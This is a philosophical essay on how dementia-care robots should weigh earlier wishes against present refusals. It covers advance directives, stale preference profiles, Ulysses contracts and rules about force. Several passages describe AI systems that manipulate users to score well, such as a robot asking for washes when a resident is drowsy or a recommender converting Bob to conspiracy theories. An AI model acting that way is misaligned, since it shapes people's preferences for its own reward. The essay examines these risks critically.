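But a strict requirement would deny a useful device to anyone who found the subject too painful or had nobody to name. It would also be hard to justify under Draper and Sorell's test, because nobody makes a middle-aged man choose a successor before he relies on a calendar app. Ruth's memory loss, unlike her age, is a relevant difference between them. Even so, a milder rule might achieve most of the benefit. The provider could ask Ruth these questions at installation and once a year, and let her decline to answer.

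London and colleagues also ask what part conversational AI might play in this planning, and in a person's care after others have taken over some of it. Sim and colleagues describe existing work on programs that extract preferences from medical records, predict when someone should begin planning, or guide people through conversations about their values. A system that Ruth used every day could raise the subject early and return to it. But it would also have to discuss when she should stop relying on it, and a company charging her a monthly fee would have little reason to bring that up promptly.

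### Whom the machine should report to

Other people can take over a task only if somebody tells them that Ruth is struggling with it, and she may not want them to know. In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), Chang, Lee and colleagues ask which of the people involved in an older person's care an AI agent should work for. They started from the premise that an older person might not trust, or even adopt, an agent that might have to report her decline to others. They ran a "speed dating" study, in which participants react to a quick series of imagined situations.

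This worry fits how some people already manage their care. *Can You Keep a Secret?* reports interviews with ten pairs of older adults with cognitive decline and their informal caregivers, held to learn how agents might help people with lower incomes and less education stay at home. The older adults gave particular tasks to particular caregivers and did not let their adult children know about all the care they received. Many had also given up some daily tasks to spare their caregivers, which lowered their quality of life. An agent that told the whole family everything would take away the control these people had kept, but one that told nobody anything might conceal that someone had stopped washing to avoid being a nuisance.

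The ACCOMPANY participants supported a similar compromise for Louis. He could choose whom the robot called after a fall and, within limits, how soon it called, but he could not prevent the call altogether. Draper and Sorell also suggest letting users pause the robot's monitoring briefly, for example to have a private conversation. They recognise that a carer might force someone to do this to hide bad treatment.

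At 68, Ruth could have said that a robot should tell the nurse about a refused wash only if her skin was at risk, and that her daughter should hear about it only from the nurse. It would have been unwise to tell the robot to answer only to her for the rest of her life. Once she could no longer notice its mistakes or give it new instructions, someone else would have to be able to correct it, but she could have chosen that person in advance.

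### Consenting to an unfamiliar machine

Informed consent normally requires a person to understand a proposed action, its risks and the alternatives, and to agree freely. If nobody had built the washing robot when Ruth was 68, she could not have understood it well enough to give this consent. She could have agreed only to a type of machine, such as one that uses water jets or one that uses an arm. Even if she had seen the exact model, 13 years of software updates might have changed how it behaved.

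People can consent to things they have never experienced. A patient agreeing to her first operation relies on the surgeon's description of a procedure that others have been through, and she can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. But if Ruth had agreed at 68 to let a robot wash her, her consent would have had to cover hundreds of washes after she could no longer reconsider it.

A trial would reduce the difficulty. Ruth could try a washing robot for a week at 75, soon after her diagnosis, and find out how its touch feels, how noisy it is and whether she prefers it to a stranger's hands. But she couldn't learn what it is like to see its arm coming towards her after she has forgotten what the robot is and that she ever agreed to it. Walsh's point about transformative experience applies here on a small scale, since nothing Ruth does at 75 can show her how the robot will seem to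 her at 81. An early start might still have a benefit unrelated to consent. Dementia makes it harder to learn to use new technology, as Palmdorf and Nadolny note, so a robot that Ruth already knew might frighten her less later.

How much she needs to know also depends on what she is agreeing to. A rough idea is enough if she only permits her carers to introduce a robot and see how she responds, because they can learn from her reaction what she couldn't have known. But to permit the robot to continue while she resists, she would need to know how frightening that will be, which nobody could have told her at 68.

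Refusing robots in advance requires less knowledge. If Ruth had written that no machine should ever wash her, the home could have complied by sending a person. Her refusal would not be legally binding in England, since it concerns personal care, but the staff would usually have little reason to ignore it. She might still have been mistaken about what she would want. Perhaps she pictured a factory robot, and at 81 she would be calmer in a cabin with warm water jets than being washed by a stranger. She could have allowed for this by giving her reason and saying when her carers could set the refusal aside: "I don't want a machine to wash me, because I'd miss having someone to talk to. If I seem happier with the machine, use it."

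## Does storing past preferences keep a robot from following a change of values?

Few people who record a wish also say when their carers should set it aside. Without such a condition, the wish stays in a robot's preference profile until someone or something changes it, and a person with dementia may be unable to ask for that. The robot may then keep acting on values she no longer holds. But if the profile changes too easily, the robot can mistake a bad week for a change of values.

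### How a profile can hold a person to old values

A profile may go out of date because nothing prompts a revision. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot that stores lasting preferences, keeps temporary requests out of the permanent record, and replaces or removes an entry when the user revises or retracts it. This works for someone who says, "I've gone off coffee," but Ruth is more likely to leave her cup full, and the robot would have to work out why.

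Language models are poor at noticing such changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on six-month conversation histories from 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but she never mentions the new preference. The models had to pick which of five replies suited each user now. All 25 chose the reply that fit the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies, and the best model was right 52.8% of the time. The researchers made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history. When they added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 percentage points, so those models could use a change once it was pointed out.

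Adding a separate memory system does not solve the problem. *DynamicMem* (2026) compared five such systems on simulated 15-month histories, and none both kept the facts that stayed true and replaced those that changed. Whatever preserved a stable fact also tended to block its replacement. The tests simulated users of chat assistants or apps, so they are weak evidence of how often a care robot would go wrong. Ruth would probably give the robot vaguer clues than these users gave.

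A robot can also detect new behaviour but treat it as a mistake. Designers have good reason to ignore some changes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some had probably reconsidered, while others may have been tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reconsideration and ignore the rest, but they found that choices alone reveal little about why people change.

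A robot that smoothed out inconsistent answers would treat Ruth's first few refusals as noise. If she kept refusing, her diagnosis would give the designers a reason to dismiss the later refusals as symptoms. Nothing Ruth did could then count as a change of values.

The third problem arises when the robot offers only what the profile predicts Ruth will like. If she disliked group singing at 68, the robot never suggests the singing session, so she never joins in and the profile gains no evidence against the old entry. Oscar discovered that he liked meatballs only because the staff made a mistake. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that people form many of their preferences by doing things, so never suggesting the session may also stop Ruth from coming to like singing.

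*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that an assistant that ties people to their present values may prevent transformative experiences. In its model, stronger anchoring to past preferences made the population worse off, and faster updating partly offset this. But faster updating would not help Ruth discover singing, because the robot would have no new evidence to update on.

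### When a profile follows every signal

A designer could avoid all this by letting Ruth's latest behaviour overwrite the profile, but the profile would then change with her health. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023) describes a resident of a senior living facility whose dexterity and mobility varied greatly depending on whether they had recently taken their medication. If Ruth's hip hurt less after a tablet, a robot that updated the profile after each visit might record that she hated washing at eight o'clock and liked it at ten, even though her view of washing may not have changed.

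A sudden change is especially hard to interpret. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep track of users, a sharp rise in someone's interest in something may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest. It recommends treating some new preferences as tentative until there is more evidence. A robot could mark Ruth's refusals as tentative in its long-term record, as long as it did not use that label as a reason to ignore today's refusal.

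The robot may also have caused the change it records. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot that adapts to a person's preferences can also change them, and may become manipulative. For example, a robot that scored well whenever Ruth accepted a wash might learn to ask when she was drowsy, or to keep asking until she gave in. Its records would then make it look as though she had come to like being washed.

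### Choosing which values to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. In its first example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The case resembles Ruth's clause about objections, although nothing suggests that Alice has lost capacity. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It does so, and she ends up content with a diet that might have horrified her before.

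The standard model of this kind of decision, a Markov decision process, has world states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same wash can therefore score high under Ruth's values at 68 and low under her values at 81.

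A designer still has to decide which θ to use. One option is to add up *R*(θₜ), the reward at each time *t* according to the person's values at that time. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob to show what can go wrong. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one loses 100 points, and each one after that earns 100, because by then he likes them. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards, so the system converts him.

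Another option is to add up *R*(θ₀), which always uses the values the person started with. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he loses interest, it draws him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he is. Using the original values can also make a person's later life arbitrarily bad by the standards they hold at that time.

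They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The last column of the table applies these objectives to Ruth.

| Objective | Whose values score the robot's actions | Difficulty in Ruth's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The robot gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end of the period | Her earlier values count for nothing, so it has even more freedom to change them |
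| Initial reward | Hers at the start, say at 68 | Nothing she comes to value later counts |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the robot | Changes caused by dementia or an infection count as natural |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the robot may not alter how they develop | Even keeping her company might be forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | The robot ignores skin damage that builds up over weeks |
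| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose between Dworkin and Dresser |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have; none may rate the robot's behaviour worse than inaction | The robot may be allowed to do nothing at all |

The natural shifts objective seems attractive because it excludes values that the robot has instilled. But it doesn't separate Ruth's considered values from the effects of her illness, which would have changed her even without a robot.

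Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, would rule out a forced wash, since Ruth at 81 would rather the robot did nothing. It might allow the robot to offer a warm flannel, if that suited both her earlier and her present values. But inaction is hard to define for a care robot. Carroll and colleagues want the system to improve on a world in which it does not exist. If a human carer would otherwise have persuaded Ruth to wash, a robot that does nothing leaves her worse off by her earlier values.

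The mathematics also cannot show whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. Ruth's move from one θ to another looks the same in the model whether she has grown wiser or lost something. The model can therefore be used to describe the disagreement between Jongsma and Sergeant about lost and chosen values, but not to settle it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose values change.

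### How quickly should an old wish fade?

A designer might give evidence less weight as it ages. If the weight halves each year, evidence keeps (1/2)ᵗ of its original weight after *t* years. Ruth's 13-year-old directive keeps 1/8192, or about 0.01%, while a push against the robot's arm yesterday keeps 99.8%. If the two started out equal, the push now counts about 8,000 times as much as the directive.

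In the weighted sum for Ruth's wash, the robot washed her despite a refusal only if the weight on her earlier wish was above 1. With decay, a directive with a starting weight of 1.1 would have fallen below 1 in about seven weeks, long before she had dementia. To stay above 1 for 13 years, the weight would have had to start above 8,192. Without decay, the weight would stay at 1.1, and the robot would wash Ruth every time she refused.

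A slower rate of decay avoids both extremes, but the choice of rate is also arbitrary. The directive keeps about a sixth of its weight with a half-life of five years, and nearly two thirds with a half-life of twenty. Studies of how often patients change their minds don't supply the right rate, because they measure how many people change their answers, not how much weight an old wish should have when a patient hasn't changed her mind.

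Weighting preferences by age also gives absurd results for long-held convictions. Ruth's decision at thirty to give up meat would now be 51 years old. With a one-year half-life, it would keep less than one part in two quadrillion of its original weight, even if she had acted on it at every meal since.

*PersonaMem-v3* suggests a better rule: reduce the weight of an old preference when later behaviour stops supporting it. Each vegetarian meal would then renew Ruth's decision. The rule is less fair to her directive, because she can't write it again. A healthy person who hasn't mentioned a wish for ten years has probably lost interest in it. But Ruth may be silent only because she can't express the wish, which Jongsma and van de Vathorst argue is different from giving it up.

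### Looking for the value behind the wish

The age of a wish matters mainly because the person's values have had more time to change, so it makes more sense to look for signs that the person still holds the value behind it. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. For Ruth, these might be a warm shower this morning, being clean, being someone who looks respectable, and self-respect. She could stop wanting the shower and keep the other three.

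Suppose Ruth pushes the robot away but still frowns at a stain on her blouse and pats her hair when visitors arrive. She seems to care about how she looks and to object only to being washed in this way, so her carers should look for another way to keep her clean. Now suppose instead that for several months she has ignored stains and mirrors and worn whatever was nearest. If she does this on good days as well as bad ones, and nobody has trained her into it, her carers have some evidence that she no longer cares about how she looks.

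This test is better than relying on a date, but it can still mislead. Ruth might ignore a stain because she can't see it, or pat her hair out of habit. Even if she no longer holds the value, under Dworkin's argument from autonomy the decision she based on it would still have authority. So the test helps carers work out whether Ruth has changed, but they still have to decide whether to follow the change.

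### Keeping a profile open to revision

The best time to revise Ruth's profile is while she can still do it herself. Reviewing it every year and after major events would help. Li and colleagues also asked 160 people to rate six preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. After 17.5% of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change was probably noise, but if a new experience can shift preferences this much within about two weeks, a diagnosis of dementia or a move into a care home should prompt a review.

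The reviewer should do more than read out old entries and ask whether they are still right. A person whose robot has offered her the same few things for years may, like Bob, confirm them because she knows nothing else. She might try something new for a week before the review, and someone other than the robot should ask the questions.

Storing Ruth's reasons with her wishes lets later carers know what to look for. If the record reads "Wash me daily, because I can't bear visitors to find me dirty," they know to watch how she behaves before a visit. Carers can also record changes they notice, such as "Since the move, she prefers a wash in the evening." The result from Li and colleagues suggests that plain statements like this would help a robot more than extra months of raw conversation.

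After Ruth loses capacity, the robot can discover new preferences by making offers. Stegner and colleagues saw the value of this when residents tried a mobile robot that delivered things such as newspapers and cups of ice. In several cases, residents had insisted that they did not need to talk to it, but once they were using it more naturally, they wanted it to stay and chat so they could get to know it. If the researchers had saved "no conversation" as a permanent setting, the robot would have left.

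These residents had refused conversation but not the robot itself. Another resident felt so uncomfortable near the robot that they withdrew from the study soon after seeing it. Stegner and colleagues worked at one facility and do not report whether anyone had dementia, so their findings do not show that Ruth would come to accept a wash. The findings do support repeating an offer that is little burden and easy to decline. A robot could suggest the singing session once a month, but it should be much more careful about repeatedly approaching someone who finds it frightening.

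A person should decide whether repeated refusals amount to a change of values. After, say, three refusals in a week, the robot could ask a nurse to check for pain or infection before anyone edits the profile. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a dementia-care system in which caregivers guide the choice of material instead of leaving the adaptation entirely to software. But a nurse can mistake a new value for a symptom, so she should write down what would persuade her that Ruth's values had changed.

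The robot should also keep a log of revisions. Replacing an entry, as *CarryOn* does, makes sense when the user made the change herself. But if carers changed Ruth's entry during an infection, they would need to restore the old one once she recovered. The log should show who approved each change, on what evidence, and how often the robot had prompted her beforehand. It would also help new staff, since Stegner and colleagues note high turnover among caregivers. However, someone who dislikes Ruth's new preferences could use the log to argue for restoring the old ones.

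### Relatives and an outdated picture

Ruth's daughter will probably have a large say in what the profile contains. Kropf would welcome this because, on his relational view, relatives who draw on Ruth's earlier self help preserve her autonomy. He expects them to set aside their own goals to some extent and give reasons for their decisions.

But even a loving and unselfish daughter may not know what her mother wants now. If she visits once a month, she may know how her mother lived for fifty years but have little idea what her mother has enjoyed since March. Kropf also cites the philosopher Oshana's description of relational autonomy as "predominantly remaining true to oneself". A daughter who took that literally might see any real change in Ruth as a loss of autonomy and feel obliged to correct it.

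If, as Kropf holds, relationships help to make people who they are, Ruth's newer relationships should count too. An aide who washes her every week, or the resident she sits with at lunch, may know things about her that her daughter doesn't. The duty to give reasons also helps, because the daughter would have to explain why she thinks the refusals come from illness, and the aide could disagree. Kropf limits his discussion of robots to early dementia, when a robot could often just ask Ruth. By the moderate stage, her carers may depend more on these other accounts.

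He also suggests that robots can be more objective than human carers because they follow their programming and have no goals of their own. This does little to protect someone whose values have changed, because a robot can consistently apply an outdated profile. The system in Bob's example manipulates him just by maximising the score it was given.

Relatives may want even more control than Kropf has in mind. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, describe an earlier trial in which older adults with cognitive impairments used a home robot called Hector. The users found it useful and enjoyable, while family members wanted to set it up and control it.

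The companion robot ElliQ has a rule that limits this kind of control. According to *Building a Companion*, when a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. Health professionals whom the user has connected to ElliQ can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. The developer's chief executive co-wrote the paper, which does not test how well the rule works.

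If Ruth's robot had this rule, her daughter could not simply enter "daily wash" and have the robot press Ruth to comply. But the company did not design ElliQ for people with dementia, and Ruth might say yes without understanding or no because she was in pain. The rule also doesn't cover a goal that Ruth set for herself at 68 and refuses at 81.

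## Should a robot ever act on an earlier wish against a present refusal?

The strongest case for holding Ruth to what she wrote at 68 comes from psychiatry. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the story of J.S., a patient who agreed to try an experimental drug and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, so the researchers withdrew him from the programme. When J.S. was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

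### Self-binding directives in episodic illness

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, describe Lucy, a professor of microbiology with paranoid schizophrenia. Whenever she has been well for a while, she decides she no longer needs her medication and stops taking it. She grows distrustful, hears voices and ends up living on the streets until the police take her to hospital. Medication then makes her well enough to go back to work. People like Lucy, who are well for long periods between episodes, can write a self-binding directive to prevent these relapses.

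Before each relapse, Lucy goes through a period that Standing and Lawlor call spiralling. Treatment at this point could prevent the relapse, but she may still have enough capacity to refuse it, and doctors must then respect her refusal. Standing and Lawlor would let her sign a contract while she is well, telling doctors to treat her when she next starts to spiral, even if she has capacity and says no.

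They offer four arguments, meant to be taken together. First, capacity comes in degrees, so Lucy may pass the usual test while spiralling and still be less capable than when she signed the contract. Second, the contract protects what she finds most meaningful in her life. Third, it restricts her only temporarily. They compare her doctors to someone who, unable to call out a warning, stops a man from walking onto a damaged bridge. He may cross if he likes once he knows about the damage, and Lucy may change or cancel the contract once she is stable. Finally, they think that doing harm is usually worse than allowing it, but that a doctor who has a duty of care, and whom Lucy asked for help in advance, may wrong her just as badly by not intervening.

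Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse*, answers the complaint that Ulysses contracts put a patient's past wishes ahead of her present ones. He argues that doctors should respect her autonomy over time by letting her shape circumstances she will have to live with. If they give her only what she wants this week, she may lose control of the months that follow.

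Doctors still have to distinguish a change of mind from a symptom. Standing and Lawlor imagine a patient called Jack. If he makes an appointment to cancel his contract, he has probably changed his mind. If he has stopped his medication and been arrested, his claim that he is fine is less convincing. Their test is whether the patient has rationally reconsidered his plan, regardless of whether his doctors approve of the decision. It comes from Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), which defends enforcing some of these contracts as a weak form of paternalism.

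Standing and Lawlor add many safeguards. Only someone who has relapsed before could write a contract, and only for a treatment she has tried and found effective. The contract would name the warning signs, the people who may intervene and a time limit, and she would review it often. It could also say how much restraint she would accept, and doctors would have to stop if the treatment required more restraint than that.

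Some laws already let people make decisions that still bind them after they lose capacity. Bielby (2012), in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, notes that Arizona and Washington let people who make a psychiatric directive choose whether they can withdraw it after losing capacity.

### Why dementia is different

Standing and Lawlor leave out patients who have lost capacity by the time the contract applies, because they consider those cases much less controversial. If Ruth can't weigh the decision about washing, her case is easier than Lucy's in one respect, because her carers would not be overriding a choice she made with capacity.

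But much of the argument for Lucy's contract depends on her getting better. Once she has, she can thank her doctors, complain that they used too much force, or cancel the contract. Ruth won't recover, so nobody can ever ask the Ruth of 68 whether the washes should go on. She is more like a man whom strangers stop at the bridge every morning for the rest of his life, without ever managing to explain why.

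Ruth also lacks the experience that the safeguards require. Lucy knows what a relapse is like and has taken the drug before. When Ruth wrote her directive, she had never had dementia, and no machine had ever washed her while she resisted.

Davis's argument applies only partly to Ruth. Like Lucy, Ruth was trying to shape circumstances she would have to live with. But Lucy can later judge the result by the standards she used when she signed, whereas Ruth may go through hundreds of washes without remembering why she wanted them.

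Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes that a person can bind herself only insofar as her earlier instruction reflects values she still holds, and does so better than her later refusal. This condition does not mention recovery. Lucy probably meets it, since she presumably still cares about her work while she is spiralling. Ruth might meet it too. If she still cares how she looks, her directive may express her values better than a push made in fright. If she has stopped caring, the directive has probably lost its authority.

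It is less clear what makes a value still Ruth's. Dworkin would say her old convictions remain hers because she never gave them up, while Sergeant would look at what she affirms now. In a later paper, *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), Franklin-Hall asks whether carers should consider values that a person holds less firmly because of dementia. Even if Ruth still values being clean, she may also value her privacy, and the push may express that value better than the directive does.

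*Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) is more favourable to the earlier wish. It uses Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves her to act. Ruth may want the robot's arm to go away without having a view on whether that desire should guide her. The paper argues that once someone can no longer form such volitions, her earlier preferences should usually take precedence. *Persons, Authority, and Advance Directives* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that self-governance depends on psychological unity, so respect for autonomy gives directives about dementia minimal weight.

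If the argument from second-order volitions is right, Ruth's push does not cancel her directive. But her carers would still need a reason to think they may carry out the directive by force.

### What a refusal can mean

Ruth's carers have to know what she is refusing before they decide whether to override her. In *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, Nordgren (2017) lists many reasons why people with dementia say no. They may not have understood the question, perhaps because the carer spoke too fast, or "no" may just be the easiest answer. They may dislike a carer who is pushy or talks to them as if they were small children. Others understand the question and have good reasons to refuse.

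A bodily refusal has at least as many explanations. The table lists some possible explanations for Ruth's push, with clues that would suggest each one.

| What the push may mean | What would suggest it | What her carers could try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | She protects her hip | Ask a nurse to examine her first |
| Fear | She startles as the arm approaches | Move the robot back and let someone she knows stay with her |
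| Cold | She pulls the towel around her | Warm the room and the water |
| Shame | She resists only while undressed | Wash one part of her at a time and keep the rest covered |
| Dislike of the machine | She lets an aide wash her | Send the aide |
| A settled wish to wash less | She refuses calmly for weeks, whoever offers | Review how often she needs a wash |

Her present wish directly conflicts with the earlier one only if the last explanation is true. In the other cases, her carers may be able to follow the directive without overriding her if they find out what is wrong.

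For showers, meals and medicines, Nordgren would have carers accept a refusal by default, because the task can often wait. When it can't wait any longer, and staff and family agree that it is in the person's best interests, they may try to change her mind. He lists eight methods, roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful:

1. giving information in a form she can follow
2. rephrasing the question
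3. giving reasons
4. nudging her, for example by inviting her out to see the roses
5. promising a reward, such as ice cream after a shower
6. appealing to a doctor's authority
7. deceiving her
8. coercing her

He thinks that if carers use coercion at all, they should reserve it for people with the most advanced dementia and for care that is urgent and essential, and keep it as mild as possible.

Some of the gentler methods respect autonomy less than Nordgren suggests. He thinks that rephrasing a question fully respects it, but one of his examples is "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" Someone with a poor memory may agree because she can't check whether that's true. A robot that learned which wording produced the most yeses could get Ruth's agreement every morning without finding out what she wanted.

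Nordgren is stricter about technology. People with dementia may refuse a device because it is unfamiliar or because they don't understand how it works. Others disliked technology before they fell ill and still do, so their earlier wish and present refusal agree. He also argues that a shower is essential while a device usually only supplements care, so carers have less reason to press anyone to accept a device. For robots, he would allow the first four methods and perhaps rewards and appeals to a doctor. He rejects deceiving people about robots, and thinks carers should probably not coerce them, because more help from a person is better.

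A washing robot doesn't fit this division well, since the wash is essential but the robot isn't. Nordgren's reasoning still suggests that if Ruth refuses the robot, the home should send a person, and should treat her as refusing the wash only if she refuses that person too. If the home has nobody to send, it would be forcing Ruth because it is short of staff, and she never agreed to be forced for that reason.

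### Why force can harm someone who lacks capacity

Even if Ruth's push expresses no considered choice, overpowering her could bruise her or make her slip on the wet floor. A patient who has agreed to a painful procedure usually knows why it is happening and that it will end, but Ruth may know neither. The fear of helpful services that Draper and Sorell warned about could also make her resist care she would otherwise have accepted.

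Nordgren takes another reason for caution from George Agich's work on old age. On this view, an old person's autonomy depends less on independence than on keeping a sense of who she is, and many people with dementia still have some of that sense. If looking respectable is part of how Ruth sees herself, this view also gives carers a reason to keep her clean, but struggling with her in the bathroom seems unlikely to help her feel respectable.

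*Persons, Authority, and Advance Directives* suggests distinguishing autonomy sharply from bodily sovereignty. The distinction is plausible in everyday cases. A stranger who handles a sleeping woman wrongs her, even though she is making no choice. If Ruth has a claim over her body that does not depend on her ability to decide, her carers can wrong her by holding her down even when they override no autonomous decision.

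Ruth does not seem to have given up this claim at 68 by telling her carers to ignore her objections, though a defender of the directive could argue that she did. Even at 68 she could not have bound a nurse to ignore a later "no", and it would be strange if losing capacity had made her permission irrevocable.

### When the carer is a robot

Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern Ulysses on a ship with an autopilot. Restraints hold him to the mast, and only a controller on shore can open them. The controller has agreed not to do so until the ship has passed the Sirens, but stays in radio contact with Ulysses throughout and could release him. If a robot washed Ruth by force while nobody was watching, there would be no person who could hear her and make it stop.

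The robot would have to judge her distress by itself. It might recognise a shout or a push but miss the distress of a woman who goes rigid and silent. Human carers miss things too, but an aide who has washed Ruth for a year knows how she normally behaves. In the Swiss study *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, a therapist said that staff always try to motivate residents at least twice, and that it is hard to know when a few more words might help. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances.

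A robot might measure force better than a nurse. If Ruth had written that she would accept a light hand on her arm and nothing more, the robot could keep its force below a fixed limit. But the same pressure can steady or terrify a person depending on whether they trust the hand, so the limit would be a poor measure of the restraint she had agreed to.

The robot could easily give Ruth reasons by reading back her own words from when she was 68, and they might persuade her. But if she answered, "That was before I came here," someone would have to apply Spellecy's test and judge whether she had reconsidered her plan, which takes more than recognising a "no".

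Even stopping needs some thought, because a robot that froze halfway through a wash would leave Ruth wet and cold, perhaps with its arm in her way. It would have to turn off the water, move back, offer her a towel and call someone. A robot has a real advantage over a tired carer because it won't lose its temper or hurry when six other residents are waiting. But it also won't get tired of asking, so it could keep asking long after a person would have given up.

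Someone must also be responsible for what happens. Nordgren quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm as saying that no amount of rules can relieve a carer of the duty to "personally assess" the wishes of people with dementia. A nurse who held Ruth's arm could explain why to Ruth's daughter and decide never to do it again. With a robot, the person who decided may be a designer who never met Ruth, or a manager who chose a setting months before. The home could make someone responsible for the robot, but unless that person could watch and intervene, she would be answering for a decision she had no part in.

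### What people in one nursing home wanted

The Swiss study had 23 participants, including eight caregivers but only five residents. They discussed a robot that reminds residents about therapy and walks with them to the session. When a resident refused to go, every group put autonomy above care, but therapists wanted the robot to report the refusal to them so that they could step in.

Safety led to more disagreement. Some residents wanted to walk back alone after therapy, but caregivers worried about accidents, so one of them put safety first. The researchers instead preferred that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept her decision and then notify staff. The study is therefore evidence that caregivers give safety great weight, but not that there is general agreement that it overrides a refusal.

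The researchers also describe earlier work by Kim and colleagues on a robot that films a bathroom to detect falls. When an older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted to respect the request immediately, while caregivers thought they needed to keep watching. This may be partly because caregivers saw watching as part of their duty.

The robot in the Swiss study escorts people and talks to them, so participants were not judging whether it should hold anyone down. If they thought a robot should accept a refusal of therapy after some encouragement, they would probably not want it to wash someone by force in routine care. Their views about emergencies are harder to guess.

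### Three rules for the robot

A designer could choose among three rules for what the robot does when Ruth refuses.

- **Always stop.** A present refusal ends the task. The robot records it for staff to read later, but doesn't ask again that day or call anyone.
- **Offer and call.** A refusal stops the robot from touching her. An earlier wish may justify further offers and a call to a human, but never force.
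- **Emergency force.** The robot follows the same rule, except that it may use brief, minimal force to prevent serious and immediate harm when nobody can arrive in time.

The table applies them to Ruth's wash and to two harder cases. In one, she refuses a heart tablet that she needs today, though at 68 she asked that her carers make sure she takes her medicines. In the other, she has fallen and tells the robot to go away.

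| Rule | The wash | The heart tablet | The fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stop | End the wash until tomorrow | Leave the tablet and record the refusal | Move away from her |
| Offer and call | Offer a flannel, try later, and call a nurse if her skin is at risk | Offer it again soon and tell a nurse while there is still time to act | Call a nurse at once, stay nearby and don't lift her |
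| Emergency force | The same, since a missed wash is no emergency | The same, since forcing a tablet into her mouth could choke her | Usually the same, since lifting her could make a fracture worse |

If the robot always stopped when Ruth refused, staff would know exactly what it would do, engineers could test the rule, and Ruth would never have to fight a machine. The best objection is that the rule treats every refusal as a settled wish. If she pushed the arm away because the water was cold, she would go unwashed all day, even if she would have accepted a wash in warmer water. The rule could also leave her on the floor with a broken hip because she was too confused to want help. Its defenders could make an exception for calling a nurse, as the ACCOMPANY participants did for Louis, but they would then have accepted part of the second rule.

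Under offer and call, Ruth's earlier wish is only a reason to try again in another way. How strongly she held it can affect how many times the robot tries, as in the weighted sum with force removed. One offer on a quiet afternoon is reasonable, but ten would be harassment even if each was polite. To limit the number, a designer could use the Nuffield Council's advice, quoted by Nordgren, to consider the strength of a person's wishes, the importance of the decision and the distress involved.

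The rule has to cover deception as well. Nordgren mentions crumbling pills into food, which he says comes close to coercion. A robot that served Ruth's breakfast could do this every day, and nobody would see her refuse the tablet again. The rule would instead require the robot to tell the nurse that Ruth had refused. The nurse could find out whether the tablet was hard to swallow, ask the doctor about a liquid form, or discuss with the doctor and Ruth's daughter whether anything more was justified.

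If the robot calls a nurse, she might use force in its place, but she would be subject to the legal limits on restraint, and she could notice that Ruth was in pain and decide against it. A more serious objection is that sometimes nobody can come. Suppose Ruth walks towards a steep, dark staircase at night, while the only aide is on another floor, and tells the robot to get out of her way. If the robot may never use force, it has to let her pass, even if it could easily stop her.

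This is the best case for emergency force, but such cases are rare. Force would seldom help when someone refuses a tablet or has fallen. Nordgren thinks people might be justified in coercing someone with advanced dementia who has broken a bone and refuses to go to hospital, but people usually have time to make that decision themselves. The best objection to the rule is that a robot will sometimes mistakenly detect an emergency and grip a frail woman who was only going to look out of the window. A care home could also gradually widen the definition of an emergency until it included a reddened patch of skin.

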